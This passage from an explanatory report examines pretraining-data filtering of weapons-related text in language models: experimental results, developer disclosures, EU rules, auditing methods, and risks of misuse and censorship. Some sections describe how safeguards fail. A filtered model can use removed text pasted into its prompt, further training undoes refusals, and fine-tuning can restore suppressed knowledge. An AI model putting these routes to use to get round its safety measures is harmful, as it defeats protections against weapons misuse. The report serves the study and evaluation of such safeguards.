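O'Brien's other main argument was about open-weight models, whose developers cannot screen requests as Anthropic does. Filtering may be worth doing for an open model even if a closed model has better protection available.

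The published results support parts of both accounts. The 2.9-point drop in Chen and colleagues' experiment fits Wei's description of a relatively small effect, though nobody outside the company can tell whether he meant that experiment or later ones. The biology study gives some support to his point about tools, since its filtered models could still use information that someone supplied to them. But that study also found a much larger effect than Chen and colleagues did, with little loss on general tests.

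Wei published no figures, so his claim about the harm to useful science is hard to check. The experiments on medicine suggest that a filter can remove most of a large subject with only slight damage to a neighbouring one, at least in small models. But a model that can pass a biology exam may still be less useful to a working biologist, and the exams in these studies would not show the difference.

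Removing data can also make a model less capable in general. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared models trained on unfiltered web text with models trained on text that had passed the usual quality filters. With little data and plenty of computing power, the larger models did best on the unfiltered text. They even benefited from extra documents with the words in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

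The possible advantage of training on unfiltered text is a weak argument against removing dangerous text. The strictest quality filter tested kept only about 2% of the original text, while the biology term list kept more than 90% of the documents. Training on an entire archive of 240 trillion tokens is also estimated to start beating training on a standard filtered version only at around 10³⁰ computing operations, some 30 million times what O'Brien and colleagues used for one model.

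O'Brien suggested a way to avoid part of the trade-off. A developer could train a model for the general public on filtered text, then train a copy of it on the removed material for registered scientists. This would suit a company that controls access to its models, but it would be riskier for an open-weight developer, because anyone who obtained the scientists' version could pass it on.

He also said that a good study of how the effects of filtering change with scale would answer many of his questions. His organisation, EleutherAI, and the research group Geodesic Research wanted to do one but lacked the computing power, and he hoped they could start in 2026. The studies by Roland and by Maiwald and colleagues have since answered some of these questions, but only for models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the protein models do not process text. A company such as Anthropic could test much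 larger models, and O'Brien said he would be delighted if it had already done such a study and published the results.

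## What developers publish and what outsiders can check

Most of what outsiders know about a model's training data comes from its model card or system card, a document the developer publishes with a release. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that mention filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. They complain that none explains precisely what the company filtered, how it did so, how much it removed or how it judged the results. Casper and colleagues add that cards often omit the amount of data filtered and the computing power used, which makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeds in one model and fails in another.

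### OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the training data for these two open-weight models, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the CBRN filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. The card's pretraining section does not specify whether the filters are term lists, classifiers or both, or how much text they removed.

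The one figure comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which reports that OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets. This is a mild measure, since a fact that appeared in 100 documents would still appear in about 50. In the trivia experiment described earlier, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. On that trend, halving the number of documents would lower accuracy by only about three points.

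OpenAI tested the finished model by training a version of gpt-oss-120b to be as harmful as possible. It concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability, the company's own threshold, for biological and chemical risk. The result helps in judging whether the release was safe, but without an unfiltered model for comparison, it doesn't show how much the filter reduced the risk. The evidence on chemistry also looks limited, because none of the five tests listed under "Biological and Chemical" has chemistry in its name.

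Casper and colleagues cite work by Wallace and colleagues that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Without knowing what the filter removed, outsiders can't tell whether it missed too many pages or whether the model learned the same information from ordinary scientific writing.

A year later, OpenAI released a far more capable closed model. The data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which mentions personal information but not CBRN. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says changes to the pretraining data helped make the model better aligned, so the company does treat this data as a way to improve safety. It may still use the CBRN filters without mentioning them in that section, or it may have decided that a closed model needs them less.

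### Other companies and open projects

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described the information they wanted to remove, compared several classifiers, and published test scores for models trained with and without the filter. But they trained those models for an experiment, so outsiders cannot learn from their post what text went into any released Claude model. Anthropic has since explained why it prefers other safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

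Google and Meta have mentioned filtering, but neither had given precise details by 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), a researcher blames competition and worries about copyright for the secrecy around pretraining. She said of filtering at the large companies, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

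Releasing a model's weights does not make its training data easier to inspect. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The safety filtering removed duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and personal data. The company plans to add detection for individual harms, which suggests that it had no separate filter for weapons content for this model.

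Reflection AI rates Beam's chemical weapons risk as "Limited", which it defines as not materially expanding the threats beyond those from comparable open models. A developer could meet that standard without removing any dangerous text from its training data, if other open models were trained on similar text. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's tests, but further training can undo this kind of behaviour.

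Apertus and Olmo 3 are among the projects that publish their training text. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues describe four kinds of filtering for Apertus, none aimed at CBRN content, and the FineWeb-style rules used for Olmo 3 aren't aimed at it either. Outsiders can at least use Infini-gram to search 4.6 trillion tokens of training text from an earlier model, OLMo 2.

The table compares these disclosures with those in the biology study by O'Brien and colleagues. The entries for Astra cover the card's data section and the EU summary discussed below, and those for Beam cover its section on safety filtering.

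| Model or study | What the filter targeted | Method | Amount removed | Evidence that it worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss | CBRN, especially biology | Filters from GPT-4o | Not given | Tests of the finished model only |
| GPT-6 Astra | Personal data, illegal content, general "safety" | General description | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic's experiment | CBRN weapons | Classifier | Score threshold of 0.939 | Scores with and without filtering |
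| Beam | Duplicates, sexual content, personal data | "Automated filtering" | Not given | Not given |
| Apertus | Copyright, opt-outs, personal data, toxicity | Public code | 5% of most web text, for toxicity | No CBRN filter to test |
| Biology study | Dual-use biology | Term list and classifier | 8.42% of pretraining documents | Scores with and without filtering |

Keyword surveys of model cards can produce false matches, just as keyword searches of a corpus can. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes lists of safety keywords based on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The CBRN list covers every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that advertised a model's coding capabilities would match even if the developer had written nothing about weapons.

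### What the EU rules add

The EU's AI Act created two new sources of information about training data: a voluntary code of practice and a public summary that developers of general-purpose models must publish. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later.

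The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does not require developers to filter their training data. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists "filtering and cleaning of training data" among examples of measures that may be appropriate, along with changing the model's behaviour and releasing it in stages. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* explains that companies that sign the code must reduce the risks they identify to an acceptable level. A company could presumably do that with request classifiers, without filtering its pretraining data.

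Companies that sign also have to send the EU's AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market, according to BCLP. Regulators may therefore learn more about a filter than the public does.

Someone looking for weapons content will find little in the public summary. According to the *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the summary should make training content more transparent and help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights.

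OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little some developers publish about their training data. The form offers three size ranges for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. OpenAI selected the last, which would also apply to Apertus and Beam. Even if OpenAI published a count for a term, nobody could calculate the term's prevalence from a range with no upper limit.

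OpenAI lists only types of site where the form calls for the most relevant domain names the company crawled. These types include research and patent repositories and document-sharing services, where an auditor would expect to find detailed chemistry. The only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl. OpenAI says its crawling began in about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, and does not explain the date.

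The form also includes a question about how the company removed illegal content. OpenAI answered that its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. This answer reveals little about CBRN text, because much of it is legal. For example, a research paper can legally contain information useful to a weapon maker. OpenAI could have described a CBRN filter in the optional box for other information about data processing at the end of the form, but it wrote "N/A" there.

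### Checking an open corpus

If the corpus is public and someone has indexed it, outsiders can repeat a published search, add terms and read a sample of the matches. For example, they could check in an afternoon whether a Spanish page in the Apertus index also counts under Italian and Portuguese. They could also sample the pages that the search did not flag, although that sample may have to be large (see the section on recall).

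If a developer claims to have filtered dual-use biology out of a published corpus, outsiders can test the claim by searching the corpus for such material. Harmless pages that the filter removed by mistake are harder to find, because they are no longer in the corpus. The Apertus developers published the code that produced their training data, so a researcher with enough computing power could rebuild the data with and without the filter and compare the two.

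An open corpus still doesn't show what the model learned, so researchers also need to test the model.

### Checking open weights without the data

Without the training data, outsiders can only test the model, and many universities could obtain the hardware to do so. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, and the smaller one runs on systems with 16 gigabytes of memory, though retraining either model takes more hardware.

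Tests can sometimes show whether a model learned something in pretraining, even if it was later suppressed. If a model does badly on questions about dual-use biology, its developers may have filtered the pretraining data or suppressed the knowledge afterwards. A researcher could try training the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which undid suppression but not filtering in the biology study. If its scores jumped, the model had probably learned the material in pretraining, even if the developers said they had filtered the data.

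Scores that stay low are harder to interpret, because a small or lightly trained model may not have learned the material even if it was in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier arguments that a model that resists many kinds of tampering probably lacks the ability altogether. But they note that tampering tests only set a lower limit on what a model can do, because someone may later find a better attack.

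A model that recites a passage from a weapons manual was almost certainly trained on it, but a model may also have been trained on passages it can't recite, as the test with old books in Apertus showed. Outsiders who have only the weights therefore have a reasonable chance of detecting that a developer's filter failed badly, but almost no chance of finding out how much text the filter removed.

### Checking a closed model

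People who use a closed model through an app or website can't see its training data or weights, and the company's safeguards make testing harder. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that protect the public version. A member of the public who gets no answer can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to share it or had its answer blocked.

Outsiders can search Common Crawl, which the EU summary names as a source. A search shows what OpenAI could have used, but not which pages passed its filters or what it added from other sources.

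Developers could let selected evaluators see more without publishing everything. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes several levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators would receive a list of the topics and websites the developer excluded and the dual-use topics it kept. Fuller access would include the filtering criteria, the proportion of data in certain categories and "controlled querying" of the datasets. An evaluator might submit a list of terms and receive counts and a few passages, without being able to copy the corpus. The developer would still have to show that the searchable copy was the one used for training.

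Shared filters would also help. If several companies used the same filter, researchers could measure its precision and recall once on a public corpus and learn something about how it performs on private data, though each company could still set its own threshold. The latest edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) makes shared filters for weapons-related text a research priority. It describes careful selection and filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open model.

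### The risk of helping people find dangerous text

Critics of openness can point out that anyone with access to an index built to find dangerous pages can use it to find them. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues describe theirs as "effectively an offline, curated, open web search engine". It also keeps old pages, including some that their owners may have taken down. A list of the matching pages would be even more dangerous because the auditors would already have done the searching.

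One reply is that the text came from the public web, where people can look for it with an ordinary search engine. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if a model with search tools can easily find harmful information online, a person could find it directly, so the model probably adds little. This argument is persuasive for widely available text, but less persuasive for a page that ordinary search engines no longer list.

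A public index could also weaken the protection that filtering gives, because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. If a developer trained a model on filtered text but published a searchable copy of the unfiltered corpus, an attacker could find the removed text there and paste it into the prompt. Indexing only the filtered text would avoid this, but it would make the filter harder for outsiders to check.

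Researchers often share sensitive material only with people who apply for it. WMDP's creators do this with the biology papers that supplied the blocklist's terms. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but held back their dataset of filtered text "in an abundance of caution". The Apertus auditors could not publish the Weaponized Words list because its owners restrict it to research teams that request access.

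They did print their list of chemicals, so they protected the slurs more than the weapons terms. Publishing the chemical names reveals little, because many chemical weapons are named in public treaty documents and a name alone doesn't tell anyone how to make one. The addresses of matching pages, the text around each match and any record of which matches contained instructions are more sensitive. An auditor could publish the size of the corpus, the number of matches and the share of sampled matches that were harmless, and show the pages only to approved reviewers.

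Restricting access makes mistakes harder to find. The public can't check a count without the search terms that produced it, and a small group of approved reviewers may all overlook the same error. Withholding an index is also less effective when the corpus is public, as FineWeb is, because others can build their own.

### The risk of censorship

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* raises a different objection, that safety methods work equally well for whoever chooses the target, including governments and companies that want to hide information for their own purposes. A program that removes pages about nerve agents can remove pages about a massacre if someone changes its keyword list. The paper considers this misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of a model's users.

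Censoring a model by filtering its pretraining data requires access to the whole training process and a great deal of computing power. It has a deeper effect than a refusal, which users can sometimes get around. The paper suggests that keyword rules are enough to remove particular facts or events, but that removing a general viewpoint takes a classifier.

The paper cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has created a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Several studies have found that Western models give censored answers when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, which the paper attributes to state influence over the available text.

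These examples show that censors use keyword filters, but not that research on weapons filtering helped them. The *Financial Times* report came out before the main experiments on filtering biology and CBRN text, and developers had been using lists of obscene words for years. Newer research could still help a censor by making classifiers cheaper and more accurate. The paper recommends competition between a variety of models, better auditing and public education. It doesn't recommend ending the research, because it describes safety work as necessary to prevent serious harm.

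Outsiders can audit an open corpus for missing material. For example, if a corpus made from Common Crawl had far fewer pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre than others made from the same snapshots, researchers could find the gap by counting pages. Outsiders can't do this with a closed corpus, and if the company reports only that it removed "harmful content", they can't tell what it removed. Such vague disclosures frustrate safety researchers and could also hide censorship.

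Developers could reduce this risk by publishing a definition of what they remove, even if they keep the exact terms private. For chemical weapons, they could start from the schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments negotiated in public. Approved reviewers could then check whether a filter had spread to other subjects. A filter defined by "core socialist values" would have no comparable boundary, so a reviewer would struggle to show that any page fell outside it.
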